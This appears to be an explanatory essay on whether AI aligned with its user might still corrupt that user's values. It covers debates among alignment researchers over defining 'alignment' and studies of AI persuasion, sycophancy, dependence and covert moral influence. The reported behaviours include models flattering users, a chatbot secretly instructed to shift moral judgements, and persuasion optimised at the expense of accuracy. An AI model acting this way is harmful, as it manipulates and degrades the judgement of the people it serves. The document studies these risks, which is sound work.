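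The result depends on the errors being independent. If the user overrated every unfamiliar outcome by the same 3 points, none would beat the best familiar one. If the user instead distrusted unfamiliar outcomes and took 10 points off each, the chance that any of the 1,000 came out on top would fall to about 3%. But this user would usually turn down an unfamiliar outcome that was really worth 15, and the protection would fail against a search through a million outcomes.

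Sharma and colleagues tested a much smaller search of this kind. Companies often train AI models with a *preference model*, which predicts which of several responses people would prefer. The researchers had Claude write 3,600 prompts that invited an AI to take over a user's decision or confirm a doubtful belief. They kept the 360 that seemed most likely to succeed and sampled 32 responses to each. Choosing the responses that a standard preference model rated highest did not much change the share of disempowering responses.

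### Manipulation by other people's AIs

Dai's other problem arises in a world with many AIs, some unaligned and some aligned with other owners. Each owner has an incentive to use AI to change other people's values to the owner's benefit, even if those people lose more than the owner gains. Dai thought two asymmetries would favour the manipulators.

Success at manipulation is easier to measure than success at defence. A manipulator can check whether the target has accepted the new values or started doing useful things for the manipulator, and an AI can learn from that result. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information and honest discussion, and nobody knows how to specify the difference. Cutting a person off from all outside contact would work, but that would have to include contact with other people, who might be repeating what an AI had told them. Dai thought such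 isolation would badly harm the person's own moral development. Christiano, who disagreed with him about priorities, also thought that deliberating correctly was much harder than manipulating values.

An experiment on political opinions shows how easily a manipulator can use such a measure. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how much 56,283 conversations with an AI changed people's opinions and trained a model to predict that change, without having to define a good argument. In new conversations, another AI wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one the model predicted would be most persuasive. For two open-source AI models, this method increased the average change of opinion by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. It made a small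 model that could run on a laptop about as persuasive as a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. The gain was smaller for models that had already been through a leading company's training.

Part of the defender's task can be measured too. In the same study, an AI with web search rated the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims, and its ratings agreed well with professional fact-checkers' ratings on a sample. A defensive AI could therefore learn to flag false statements of fact. It would help much less against a misleading moral argument whose factual claims are all true. The manipulator's success is also harder to measure for values than for opinions, because people can say they agree without changing what they care about, and it may take months to find out whether they have changed.

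Simple defences have done poorly so far. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared three kinds of label with no label. The labels changed what people thought of an AI that flattered them, but did not stop it from influencing them.

Dai's other asymmetry is between people with simple values and people who are unsure of theirs. Someone who is certain that only the glory of their god matters can tell an AI to block any message that might change their mind. Dai could not give that order, because he thought he still had things to learn about morality, some of them from other people. His AI would have to decide which arguments to let through. He admitted that he might be willing to manipulate people whose values were very likely wrong, especially if they were trying to manipulate him, but he expected them to be better protected than he would be.

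If he is right, the contest favours the people least willing to reconsider. But even someone with simple values loses something by shutting out messages, because a filter strict enough to stop every clever argument would probably also stop warnings, offers of trade and news of better ways to reach that person's goals. The advantage is greatest for someone who already has enough resources to manage without other people.

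In 2019 Dai made a related argument about mistakes in general, in comments on Christiano's essay *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that whatever strategy an unaligned AI uses to influence the distant future, a similarly sized group of people could use a comparable one and gain as much influence. Dai replied that an AI that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than one that acts on what the user really wants, especially when unaligned AIs can exploit those mistakes. Christiano answered that he had in mind broad wishes, such as making money and staying in control of it, so the AI would not have to follow a user's bad business plan. But he worried that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time. Broad instructions protect people from errors about how to get what they want, but protect them less once someone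 has persuaded them to want something else.

### Four objections

Commenters asked how a person's values could be wrong by their own standard. Dai answered that values are more or less random outside a small region. One commenter objected that all basic values are arbitrary, because if a basic value had a reason behind it, that reason would be the real basic value. Dai said he had no definitive answer, but he thought people would regard a value they learned in childhood, or one with a deep philosophical justification, as less arbitrary than one caused by a cosmic ray hitting their brain. A random reaction to a bizarre situation seemed to him more like the value caused by a cosmic ray.

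The same commenter expected to feel indifferent between two completely alien situations rather than rank them at random. Dai partly agreed. He wrote that people's values apply to their mental picture of a situation, and that they can't form a picture if the situation is too alien. But the part of the mind that forms these pictures may have its own adversarial examples. He suggested that many ineffective charities work this way, by giving donors a false impression of how much they are helping. Such donors have a mistaken belief, even though their values are good. This makes the objection less reassuring, since an AI could lead people badly astray without exploiting any flaw in their values.

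The commenter also doubted that an aligned AI would corrupt anyone by accident. If you think it is wrong to corrupt people's values, an AI that shares your values will think so too, and if it is much smarter than you, it will foresee the danger. In the numerical example, an AI could avoid the trap if it knew how unreliable the user's scores were. If the true values of unfamiliar outcomes vary around 0 as widely as the errors do, then on average half of any score is error. A score of 16 would suggest a true value of about 8, so the AI would stay with the familiar outcome worth 10.

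That calculation requires the AI to know where the familiar region ends and how large the errors are beyond it. Dai replied that even an AI trying hard not to corrupt him might face many choices it could not make alone, and not know how to ask him about them safely. A very cautious AI would do nothing or settle for many poor options that seemed safe, while a less cautious one might corrupt him anyway. He added that other people may care less than he does about corruption, and that under some alignment schemes their AIs would care no more than they do. The commenter saw this as an ordinary conflict between people with different values. Dai thought that not caring was probably a mistake, and that helping someone's AI correct it would benefit everyone.

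Another commenter argued that the problem is hopeless if people can never identify the situations in which their values fail. If they can, as with addiction to social media, the commenter said, then their complete values are sound after all, and so is an AI with an accurate model of people. This argument ignores timing. People may recognise a mistake only after an hour or twenty years, when they may already have sent the message or lost the marriage. Some people may also recognise a mistake that others never see. An AI might even correctly predict that its user will regret a choice and still help with it, if its designers built it to follow the user's present wishes.

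The last objection was that manipulation is only one of many bad things that competing AIs could do to each other's owners, and that it would be better to avoid such competition. Dai agreed that AIs might solve the general problem by becoming very good at cooperating, perhaps by merging in a way that each side could verify. But he expected the terms of a merger to reflect how much power each side had beforehand. People with complex and uncertain values would be in a weak position if others could easily manipulate them, so they would get a poor deal even without any fighting. This is a good reason to study manipulation separately, although it depends on the asymmetries being large.

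### Changed opinions

There was little evidence about how conversations with AI affect people when Dai wrote, and although there is now a good deal, most of it concerns opinions. In the 2025 study of political persuasion, 76,977 British adults talked to AI models about one of 707 issues and rated their agreement with a statement before and after. The researchers told the models which side to argue for. The average persuasive conversation shifted opinion by about 9 points out of 100, and between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month.

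Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight hours on paid research. They moved opinions 8.3 points further than a chat on a neutral topic did, and the AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Speed and volume seem to explain most of the difference. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it did about as well as debaters who had practised against AI.

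How much people thought their persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. But five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In another part of the study, AI persuaded people to give about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional fundraisers did, but roughly four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

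A single conversation therefore leaves only a little lasting change, though this is not evidence about the effect of daily conversations over several years. The AI models were also most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Someone who changes their mind about a housing policy after hearing a lot of statistics may still care about the same things as before.

In those experiments the AI was trying to persuade. Dai's accidental routes are closer to *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI models to flatter users and agree with them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. They then asked 800 participants to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic AI or a more critical one. On seven-point scales,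 those who talked to the sycophantic AI rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. In another experiment, telling participants that the advice came from an AI rather than a person did not significantly change these effects.

An earlier version of the paper from 2025 contains a possible explanation. The sycophantic AI's replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or their point of view. Participants may have cared about that person as much as ever but thought about them less.

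Cheng and colleagues compared two kinds of AI, so their results don't show whether people would have judged better with no AI. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a group that had no chat. Its 1,500 participants each completed ten of 30 tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger, choosing investments and judging public policies. Participants first said which way they were leaning. An ordinary AI then gave them 63% more arguments for that side than against it, but the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to grow.

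An AI that pulled everyone towards its own opinion would also narrow the gap, so agreement alone doesn't prove better judgement. But in tasks with a correct answer, the AI made people somewhat more accurate, which suggests that they were learning from it. When the researchers made the AI much more sycophantic, the gap shrank less, but it was still no wider than among people who had no chat. This is good evidence that sycophantic advice does not usually make people's views more extreme, but weaker evidence about quarrels with a partner or friend, where people have more at stake and the AI is given only one side.

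### Changed reliance

An AI might change whom people turn to for advice without changing their opinions. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again, even though it had made them less inclined to apologise. This preference seems to have limits, since Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extremely sycophantic AI less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, which was already fairly sycophantic. People may like about as much agreement as current models give them, in which case companies have little reason to increase or reduce it.

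*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people for longer. Its five experiments had 3,075 participants in total. One experiment randomly assigned people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI, and tracked how they felt about their relationships. Over time, sycophantic AI made dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding. If that effect lasts, people could lose some of the friends who might otherwise tell them they were changing for the worse.

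Sharma and colleagues found severe cases of reliance in real conversations with Claude. Some users asked it what to do before almost every action, down to whether to shower or eat first. Among conversations with at least moderate signs of dependence, about a quarter came from users who seemed to have no working support from other people. These records can't show whether relying on AI had isolated these users or they had turned to it because they were already isolated. Among conversations that users gave feedback on, those with the potential to disempower the user became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kinds of people giving feedback may have changed.

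People can rely on an AI without it corrupting their values. Sharma and colleagues point out that children reasonably defer to their parents and patients to their doctors, and that someone who loses the ability to navigate by the stars but has GPS is no worse off. Reliance matters to Dai's argument because it gives an AI more opportunities to influence someone and leaves fewer other people to notice if something goes wrong.

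### Changed values

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that conversations had already distorted users' beliefs, actions or value judgements. They found distorted beliefs in about one conversation in 2,000, distorted actions in about one in 5,600, and no distorted value judgements.

Their method could hardly have found distorted value judgements, because it could detect one only if the user recognised the harm and said so in the same conversation. Someone whose values have changed may never see the change as harmful. Even users who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept them and expressed no regret, and users rated conversations with signs of such beliefs more favourably than average. The result is therefore compatible with value corruption being either very rare or fairly common but undetected.

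*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment that is the closest thing to a direct test. On a nine-point scale, 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Each participant then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot that was secretly instructed to change their rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above five and for strictness if it was below. Participants discussed four other cases with a chatbot that avoided moral questions.

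Among the 47 people who came back two weeks later, ratings that the chatbot had tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation, and to 6.8 at the follow-up. In the 26 people for whom the researchers could compare both directions, ratings that it had tried to raise went from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Ratings of the other cases did not change significantly. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, so they probably did not notice that one was trying to influence them.

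These changes lasted better than one might expect from a brief chat, but the study's design has a weakness. When people rate something twice, very high ratings tend to fall and very low ones tend to rise, because some of the first ratings were extreme by chance. The chatbot always pushed ratings in the direction they would tend to move anyway. The comparison cases averaged close to the middle of the scale, so they would not reveal this effect. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled it out, but a chatbot that sometimes argued for an even more extreme rating would provide a clearer test.

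It is also unclear whether the participants' values changed. Someone might care about fairness as much as before but decide that the manager did less wrong because the relative probably needed the money. After the chatbot argued for leniency, participants rated the act as less immoral but did not want significantly less punishment. After it argued for strictness, they wanted more punishment, but only at the two-week follow-up. A real change in how much someone cares about fairness should affect both judgements and carry over to cases they never discussed with the chatbot.

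## Why intent-alignment researchers treated it as a separate problem

Most of the alignment researchers who answered Dai in 2018 accepted that a helpful AI might damage its user's values. They disagreed with him about whether preventing this was part of the alignment problem, and about how much effort it deserved. The two questions are separate, but many researchers also used "alignment" to mean whatever they thought most urgent, so an argument about one tended to become an argument about the other.

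### What Christiano meant by "aligned"

In April 2018 Christiano defined an AI, A, as aligned with its operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." The Alignment Forum republished the definition that November. He compared A to a human assistant doing their best for an employer. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or not realise that the employer would mind it. They may even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Christiano counted the assistant as aligned in all these cases because he used the word to describe motives. Knowing more would make the assistant better at the job but not more aligned.

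In Christiano's example, A thinks that H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but H prefers oranges. "A is trying to do what H wants" is false on the *de re* reading, which is that A is trying to get the particular thing H wants, oranges. Christiano intended the *de dicto* reading, which is that A is trying to get whatever H wants. This is true, because A is mistaken only about what that is.

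The same reasoning covers moral errors. Suppose H wants to treat a sick employee fairly, and A wrongly concludes that fairness permits dismissing them. A is still trying to do what H wants, so it is aligned. Christiano wrote that his problem was to get an AI to try to do the right thing, and that working out what is right was a different problem. An aligned AI could also make mistakes when trying to follow H's wishes about when to ask questions. Dai's worry that badly chosen questions might harm someone's judgement is about a mistake of this kind.

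Christiano called the definition extremely imprecise, and said "what H wants" was even more troublesome than "trying". In another discussion that year, Dai tested the definition with an AI that runs simulations of suffering minds because it never realized that its user would object. Christiano classed this as a moral error by an aligned AI. Dai asked how bad such errors could get before nobody would describe the AI as trying to do what the user wants. In the same comment, he suggested measuring alignment as the percentage of the greatest possible value that an AI would achieve with unlimited computing power.

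Christiano had no exact answer, but he thought every other definition had the same problem. An AI that never made a morally relevant mistake would need to know every relevant fact about the world and morality, so anyone who talks about "aligned" or "safe" AI must mean something less demanding. He objected to the percentage because it would count failures that have nothing to do with alignment, such as accidentally blowing up the world in a physics experiment.

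### Motivation and competence

The most influential defence of the definition was Shah's comment on the November version. Researchers had usually divided the problem of building good AI into *definition* (specifying the behaviour they want) and then *optimisation* (getting a system to produce it). Shah read Christiano as dividing it into *motivation* (getting an AI to try to do what people want) and *competence* (making it able to succeed).

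He preferred this division partly because people already show that the motivation half is achievable. He could imagine a person who sincerely wants to help him, but not one who could write down the best possible behaviour for his goals. He also thought mistakes would do less harm under this division, since a well-meaning AI that lacks some ability would probably cause small problems, while a powerful optimiser with a slightly wrong definition might produce something terrible. He listed drawbacks as well, including that the division was informal and few people had worked with it.

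Language models later provided a practical example of the distinction between ability and intent. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, a blog post by a co-author of the later paper on gradual disempowerment, describes how GPT-3 could continue a list of fruits translated into French but would not follow instructions. The model already had the ability, and developers used alignment techniques to get it to act as though it wanted to do what users asked.

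Motivation and competence are harder to separate when an AI contains a person or an imitation of one. Dai imagined a perfect imitation of someone who sincerely wants to help H. To make the imitation more capable, its designers let it question a superintelligent Oracle, and it carelessly asks something that leads the Oracle to pursue a destructive plan. Shah at first called this a failure of competence, because the imitation meant well. When Dai asked about the imitation and the Oracle as one system, Shah said that the system had no single motivation, but that if he had to apply the division he would call it a failure of motivation. Christiano answered that the combined system is not aligned in situations where the imitated person would ask such questions.

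On Christiano's own account, then, a well-meaning person's poor judgement can make a system unaligned. This gives Dai only limited support, because the person in the example is a component of the AI, while most of Dai's concern was with the user outside it. But it shows that designers who build AI out of human judgement have to address human failings themselves rather than leave them to another field.

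Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher who wanted mathematical guarantees of safety, disputed the claim that incompetence is fairly harmless. She argued that a well-intentioned AI might become convinced that it is inside a simulation run by a hostile AI, and carry out a sophisticated plan that is catastrophic for its user. She also asked about an AI that learns values by watching behaviour but infers an entirely wrong goal because it starts from bad assumptions about people. It is hard to say whether such an AI is mistaken about what the user wants or is pursuing something else.

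Shah thought the catastrophic case was possible but would be surprising, and he defended working on an incomplete solution with an analogy. In it, you have to say whether 21 coin tosses will produce more heads or tails. One machine is easy to build but misreports each toss 1% of the time. The other is perfect, but you have only a 50% chance of finishing it before you need it. With the first machine, you would be wrong about 3% of the time. If you tried to build the second and guessed whenever you failed, you would be wrong 25% of the time.

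The analogy supports starting with motivation if the remaining errors are small and unrelated to one another. It gives much less support if, as Dai feared, the same unfamiliar conditions make many people's judgement fail together.

### Reasons for keeping the problems apart

Christiano explained in the original post that he chose a narrow definition because broader ones include many problems that he thought were much less urgent and probably needed completely different techniques.

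Christiano added in reply to Dai that changing values are not really a problem about AI. Over the last few centuries people have taken different kinds of jobs, sent their children to compulsory schools, grown less close to their families and become less religious. He found it plausible that these changes had done more than AI will to alter people's values in ways they would not have endorsed. He accepted that AI would bring the problem forward and might not speed up solutions to match. But unlike compulsory schooling, an aligned AI would at least be trying to limit the damage.

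Some of the work can also wait, because people do not need to know how to reason well about their values until they start doing so. Christiano conceded, however, that helping them avoid errors before then might be more urgent. When he listed the most serious AI problems other than alignment, he named access to destructive technologies and access to further AI that existing alignment methods do not cover. He saw both as cases of a more general problem: AI may be better at tasks with rapid feedback than at tasks without it. He considered moral and philosophical competence part of the same problem, so he saw Dai's concern as related to his own.

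Shah's hope that a well-motivated AI would help people understand their values depended on who was in charge. At one extreme, the AI's operators agree that they need to learn how to do philosophy well before they make permanent decisions, and a well-motivated AI would help them, for instance by offering arguments it believed to be true. At the other extreme, the operators see no such need, and Shah was very pessimistic about any AI raising the matter and pursuing it anyway. A technical remedy would have to make the AI act against its operators' wishes, possibly even their considered wishes, and he did not see how to design that or why anyone would use it. He preferred social remedies, such as persuading people to be cautious.

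Dai thought this relied too much on cooperation. If people could agree to postpone dangerous uses of AI until they understood their values, he asked, why could they not also postpone AI until someone had solved the problem of motivation, making that problem less urgent too? Shah answered that AI development was already under way and hard to interrupt, whereas people had not yet settled how they would use advanced AI, and they find it easier to accept rules that bind only their future selves. Dai asked whether the same argument would have held when AI development was itself new, in which case people should have found it fairly easy to agree not to start.

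He also questioned the idea that an AI could avoid irreversible actions with large effects until people knew what they wanted, because which effects count as large depends on one's values. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering might think they should spend everything they have to prevent the settlement of space, and that doing anything else causes large and permanent harm. Another researcher replied that an AI could limit its impact without knowing anyone's values, by avoiding actions that greatly change how well it could achieve even randomly chosen goals. He reported unpublished experiments in which this worked. This method may prevent sudden disasters, but an AI can't use it to determine whether a persuasive argument is about to damage its user's judgement.

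### Dai's case against the division

Dai agreed that separating motivation from competence could be useful, but he objected that it moved problems he considered crucial from "alignment" to "competence" and suggested that they mattered less. These problems included helping people understand their values and defending those values against manipulation. He did not think the division between motivation and competence matched the division between more and less urgent problems. He felt that using Christiano's definition implied agreement with Christiano's priorities, even when everyone knew which definition he was using.

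Christiano conceded part of this. He wrote that it was bad "to use a definitional move to try to implicitly prioritize or deprioritize research", and that he should not have given lower urgency as a reason for his definition. He still wanted a name for the narrower problem because he particularly cared about it and wanted to discuss it separately. Later in the same thread, he reread the post and took back some of the concession, deciding that its wording was basically what he had meant. His reason was that a term is more useful if it covers one important problem than if it mixes important problems with less important ones.

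They also disagreed about how to describe the neglected problem. Christiano said that society's values will change over time and that people have preferences about how they change. Dai compared this with saying that mathematicians' beliefs will change and that they have preferences about how, when most mathematicians would say they want true beliefs. If there are also truths about what someone should value, people can be wrong about how they want their values to develop, and an AI that follows their preferences will help them go wrong. Dai thought Christiano's wording made the problem sound easier and less serious than it might be.

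Christiano replied that if there are moral truths, the problem might be easier, because people would have a fixed standard to correct themselves against. He also explained that by "want" he had always meant something idealised and hard to define, close to what Dai called a person's true values, rather than a passing wish. Dai acknowledged that he had missed or forgotten this, but said that readers would keep making the same mistake, because in ordinary English "what people want" means what they currently think they want.

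This clarification removes much of the disagreement about the definition. Suppose a user captivated by a new ideology asks an AI to cut off every friend who argues with them. An AI that simply obeys is aligned if "what H wants" means the request, but an aligned AI has a reason to hesitate if it means what H would want on careful reflection. Even then, the AI may wrongly predict that H would approve on reflection, cause harm by helping, and still count as aligned. Under Christiano's definition, an aligned AI therefore has a reason to care about its user's failings, but whether it handles them well depends on its competence, which was Dai's original complaint. Dai also argued that nobody can say what alignment with a user means without some account of how that user fails, and this argument applies to the word "reflection". His example of a user with only partly formed values shows that an AI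 needs to know which of a person's judgements to count.

### How much each side thought was at stake

Several of the people involved expressed their views as numbers, but these are rough guesses about different things, so comparing them directly is misleading.

In the November 2018 discussion, Christiano estimated a chance of more than one in three that AI would become clearly superhuman within 20 "subjective" years (roughly, years measured by how much thinking and change they contain). In that case, he expected alignment failures to destroy perhaps 20% of the future's total value. A one-in-three chance of losing 20% is an expected loss of about 6.7%, which spread over 20 years gives his figure of 0.3% a year. He guessed that trying to influence how society's values change was "maybe 10x less cost-effective" than working on alignment.

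Dai took this to mean that Christiano expected changes in values to make the future only 2% worse, a tenth of 20%. Christiano corrected him, saying that the factor of ten compared how much good an extra unit of work would do on each problem, and that he had not estimated the total loss.

Dai himself thought the two risks were comparable. If superhuman AI arrived within 20 subjective years, he put the existential risks from well-motivated AI corrupting human values and from badly motivated AI at above 20% each. He admitted that he did not know how to argue for this.

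Christiano sketched a possible argument for concern. Human values might be so sensitive to circumstances that one generation of change could halve the value of the future, and there was perhaps a 50% chance that AI would speed up such changes much more than it sped up understanding of how to prevent them. His two main doubts were that people who cared about the problem already had a reasonable idea of how to protect themselves, provided that someone solved alignment, and that most other people did not care how their values changed, so a lack of research was not what put them at risk. Dai answered that if users don't care, the designers of their AI have more influence over what happens to them, so it matters more that the designers know what they are doing. He also thought a few designers would be easier to persuade than every user.

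Still, they nearly agreed on what the field should do. Dai guessed that about 20 people were working full-time on AI motivation and nobody on value corruption. If the number of researchers should be proportional to the risk, two people should be working on even a risk one-tenth as large. Christiano said ten people on motivation for each person on changing values seemed about right, and that he would be happy to fund such work.

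In 2021 Dai asked what share of the future's potential value people would lose by failing to deliberate well. His own answer was "easily >50%". Christiano guessed people would lose 10% from failures that the wisest living people could avoid, and another 10% from harder ones. He thought the main danger in the easier cases was that people might permanently lock in a bad view, and called this one of his largest concerns about AI after alignment.

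A later exchange produced the widest gap. A researcher who put intent alignment first compared it with the danger that people would use AI to persuade one another of harmful ideas, and offered some "very fake numbers":

- Alignment was 100 times more likely to be an existential problem at all.
- A piece of work on alignment was 10 times more likely to address the right problem.
- Such work was 10 times harder to produce.

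Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third makes work on alignment about 100 times as valuable. Dai himself put the ratio of the two risks between 1 and 5. He pointed out that if the risk from alignment was 10%, the researcher's figures implied a risk from persuasion of only 0.1%, and the researcher agreed.

That figure is the chance of a catastrophe that solving persuasion alone would have prevented. The researcher thought that a world bad enough at cooperating to be ruined by persuasion would probably be ruined by something else anyway, and the figure doesn't count worlds that would be ruined either way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that harmful persuasion would be enough to ruin the future in 5% of possible worlds, but that another failure would also ruin it in 49 out of 50 of those worlds. The risk by this measure is 0.1%, although persuasion is a serious problem in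 5% of worlds. Part of the gap may therefore come from the choice of measure.

Christiano gave another set of probabilities in April 2023, which *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces. He estimated a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. AI takeover accounted for 22 points of this and extinction from other causes for another 9, leaving 15 for everything else, including people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments.

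| Who and when | What the number measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2018 | Share of the future's value lost to misalignment, if AI is superhuman within 20 subjective years | About 20% |
| Christiano, 2018 | Cost-effectiveness of influencing how values change, compared with alignment work | About one-tenth |
| Dai, 2018 | Existential risk from well-motivated AI corrupting values, on the same condition | Above 20% |
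| Dai, 2021 | Share of potential value lost through failures to deliberate | Above 50% |
| Christiano, 2021 | The same | About 20% |
| Advocate of intent alignment, later | Chance that solving AI persuasion alone would prevent an existential catastrophe | About 0.1% |
| Christiano, 2023 | Chance of irreversibly messing up the future in ways other than takeover or extinction | 15% |

The last figure is about two-thirds of Christiano's figure for takeover, which looks much closer to Dai's view than a factor of ten does. But it covers more than value corruption, and it doesn't measure how much a researcher could lower the risk. One reader of the 2023 figures said that if the risk was so large and so neglected, working on it might be a great opportunity. Another replied that the risk would probably be much harder to influence than takeover, because it would come later, when people could already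 use a huge amount of superhuman AI labour.

### The exchange with Leike

DeepMind's 2018 agenda on reward modelling shows how researchers could acknowledge the human problem and still exclude it. In *reward modelling*, a system learns from a user's feedback what the user intends, and a second process trains an agent to do well by that learned standard. For tasks too complex for the user to judge, other agents help with the judging. Leike explained this under Vika's post with an example in which one agent proposes a plan, x, and another points out its biggest weakness, y. The human decides whether the plan is still acceptable, a verdict written φ(x, y). The first agent wins if it finds a plan that survives every criticism:

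∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

In this formula, φ is the human's verdict, which may be wrong. If some plans exploit a flaw in the human's judgement that no criticism can correct, the first agent can win by finding such a plan. A critic helps when the human has overlooked a weakness in the plan, but it may not help when the human sees the weakness and wrongly decides that it doesn't matter.

Dai asked whether DeepMind's researchers considered the problem of unsafe users part of their agenda or part of the company's general responsibility for safety. Leike said that the problem was important but outside the paper's scope, and that the researchers were definitely thinking about it. They had chosen to study one agent and one user because they thought this was the hardest technical part of alignment.

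Dai did not think this was a natural place to draw the line, since a single user can be unsafe too and there are probably ways to help within that setting. He said he would accept the defence of the paper that nobody yet knew how to align an agent even with a user who was assumed to be safe, and that solving this easier problem might provide tools for the full one. But he thought researchers who take this approach should say which problems would remain if they succeeded, so that alignment does not look easier than it is.

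His suggestion seems fair to both sides. Scientists often start with a simplified case, which does harm only if people forget that it is simplified. Leike replied in a comment, which many readers of the paper would never see.

### The dispute over the word

Christiano called his subject "AI control" until Rob Bensinger of MIRI suggested "alignment" in a 2017 email discussion. Christiano understood the word to refer to the relation between developers and the AI they build, and thought his definition matched what MIRI meant. He pointed to a 2014 document in which MIRI called a system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals", and said that nearly all the problems people studied as alignment fitted his definition.

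Dai believed that MIRI had used "alignment" more broadly. He cited a page on Arbital, an online encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed, that defined it as the whole research topic of developing advanced AI that produces good outcomes in the real world. That definition would include helping people understand their values. He also worried that if Christiano said he was optimistic about alignment, readers who had the broad meaning in mind would think he was optimistic about much more than he was.

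Dai and Christiano tried several compromises on terminology in 2018. Dai favoured "AI motivation" for the narrow problem, but Christiano thought this made AI sound too human and would require renaming most existing work. Christiano proposed "beneficial AI" for the broad problem and "alignment" for the narrow one. Dai said this was best on the merits of the words alone and that he would accept it if everyone else did, but they never arranged such an agreement.

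The argument resumed in 2023, when a contributor to the Alignment Forum complained that people were using "alignment" to mean three things: getting AI to do what we want, getting it to try to do what we want, and preventing human extinction. The contributor wanted to keep the word for the second. They separated it from the third because perfect intent alignment might not be safe, since "the world might end by noon" if everyone woke up a million times smarter tomorrow. This reasoning resembles Dai's argument about people.

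Dai had said in 2018 that he did not know how to find out when the Arbital page was written. He now dated it to 2015 and cited a 2017 document in which Christiano himself had defined alignment as building AI that robustly advances human interests. Christiano at first thought the page came after his own usage, then found he had misread the evidence and agreed that the broad usage came first. Dai argued that people should return to the original meaning, or say "AI x-safety" (safety from existential risks) where that meaning might cause confusion. Christiano replied that the broad definition was extremely bad because it would turn research on AI ethics, and even on making AI more capable, into alignment research, since almost everyone who works on AI thinks their work will improve its effects.

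Judging by this page, Dai was right about the history, but which definition came first doesn't settle which is more useful. The broad Arbital definition covers human safety problems but makes it hard to say what an alignment researcher does. Christiano's definition makes that much clearer but leaves those problems without a name.

*"AI Alignment" is a Dangerously Overloaded Term* proposes the new words *aimability*, for making AI do what its developer or user intends, good or bad, and *goalcraft*, for choosing goals that lead to the best outcomes. Neither word obviously covers an AI that changes its user's goals while carrying them out. In *Paul Christiano named as US AI Safety Institute Head of AI*, a 2024 discussion, a commenter from the safety organisation Redwood Research used "alignment research" to mean work on making models that do not perform much worse than they can and do not deliberately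 try to kill people, a definition that excluded Redwood's own research.

Someone involved in MIRI's choice of the word "alignment" recalled in another thread that it was meant to replace "Friendly AI", which sounded as though the whole problem was giving AI good values. This person had given up hope of a uniform definition and recommended saying "intent alignment" or "outcome alignment" whenever the difference mattered.

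Even "intent alignment" has since acquired a second meaning. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* uses it for an AI that "behaves as intended" and contrasts it with *value alignment*, in which an AI acts on someone's values. The assistant who buys apples for a person who prefers oranges is intent-aligned in Christiano's sense but not in this one. The post also warns that equating solving alignment with making AI go well assumes away important problems. People and organisations tend to be selfish and short-sighted, and AI aligned with them might have the same faults.

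### Whether the researchers changed their minds

In his December 2021 interview with Filan, Christiano still defined alignment as an AI trying to do what you want it to do. He said that a failure of alignment was the way AI could go badly that he thought about most often, though not the only one. By then he also described intent alignment as one step towards the larger goal of letting people work out what they want without competition with one another forcing them into bad choices. His estimates from 2021 and 2023 show that he took the other dangers seriously, but he gave no comparable figure in 2018, so they do not show that his estimate of those dangers had risen.

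Shah has also continued to define the problem by intentions, although the 2025 DeepMind paper he led refers to the developer's intentions rather than the user's. If anything, this moves the definition further from Dai's concern, because an AI could follow its developer's intentions perfectly while its user's judgement failed. Leike's reply to Dai explained the limits of one paper in 2018 and does not show what he came to think later, at OpenAI or Anthropic.

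## Proposed remedies for unsafe humans

Even if alignment is defined to exclude human safety problems, an AI's design still has to address them, because the AI must get its idea of a good outcome from somebody. Dai, Christiano and Shah discussed four ways to make this safer. An AI could answer to people who reason in better conditions than real life offers, ask real people only questions they can handle, learn from specially trained supervisors, or become good at philosophy itself. All four still rely on somebody's judgement, though often judgement exercised earlier and more calmly.

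### Idealised humans

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) described an AI that would take its values from an *idealised human*, a real or simulated person imagined reasoning in safe conditions. *Indirect normativity* is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for giving an AI a goal by describing a process that would work out what is good, instead of describing what is good. Extrapolated volition does this for humanity as a whole, but Christiano's process needed only one person. The AI would adopt whatever values a simulation of that person's brain eventually settled on in a hypothetical environment with powerful resources.

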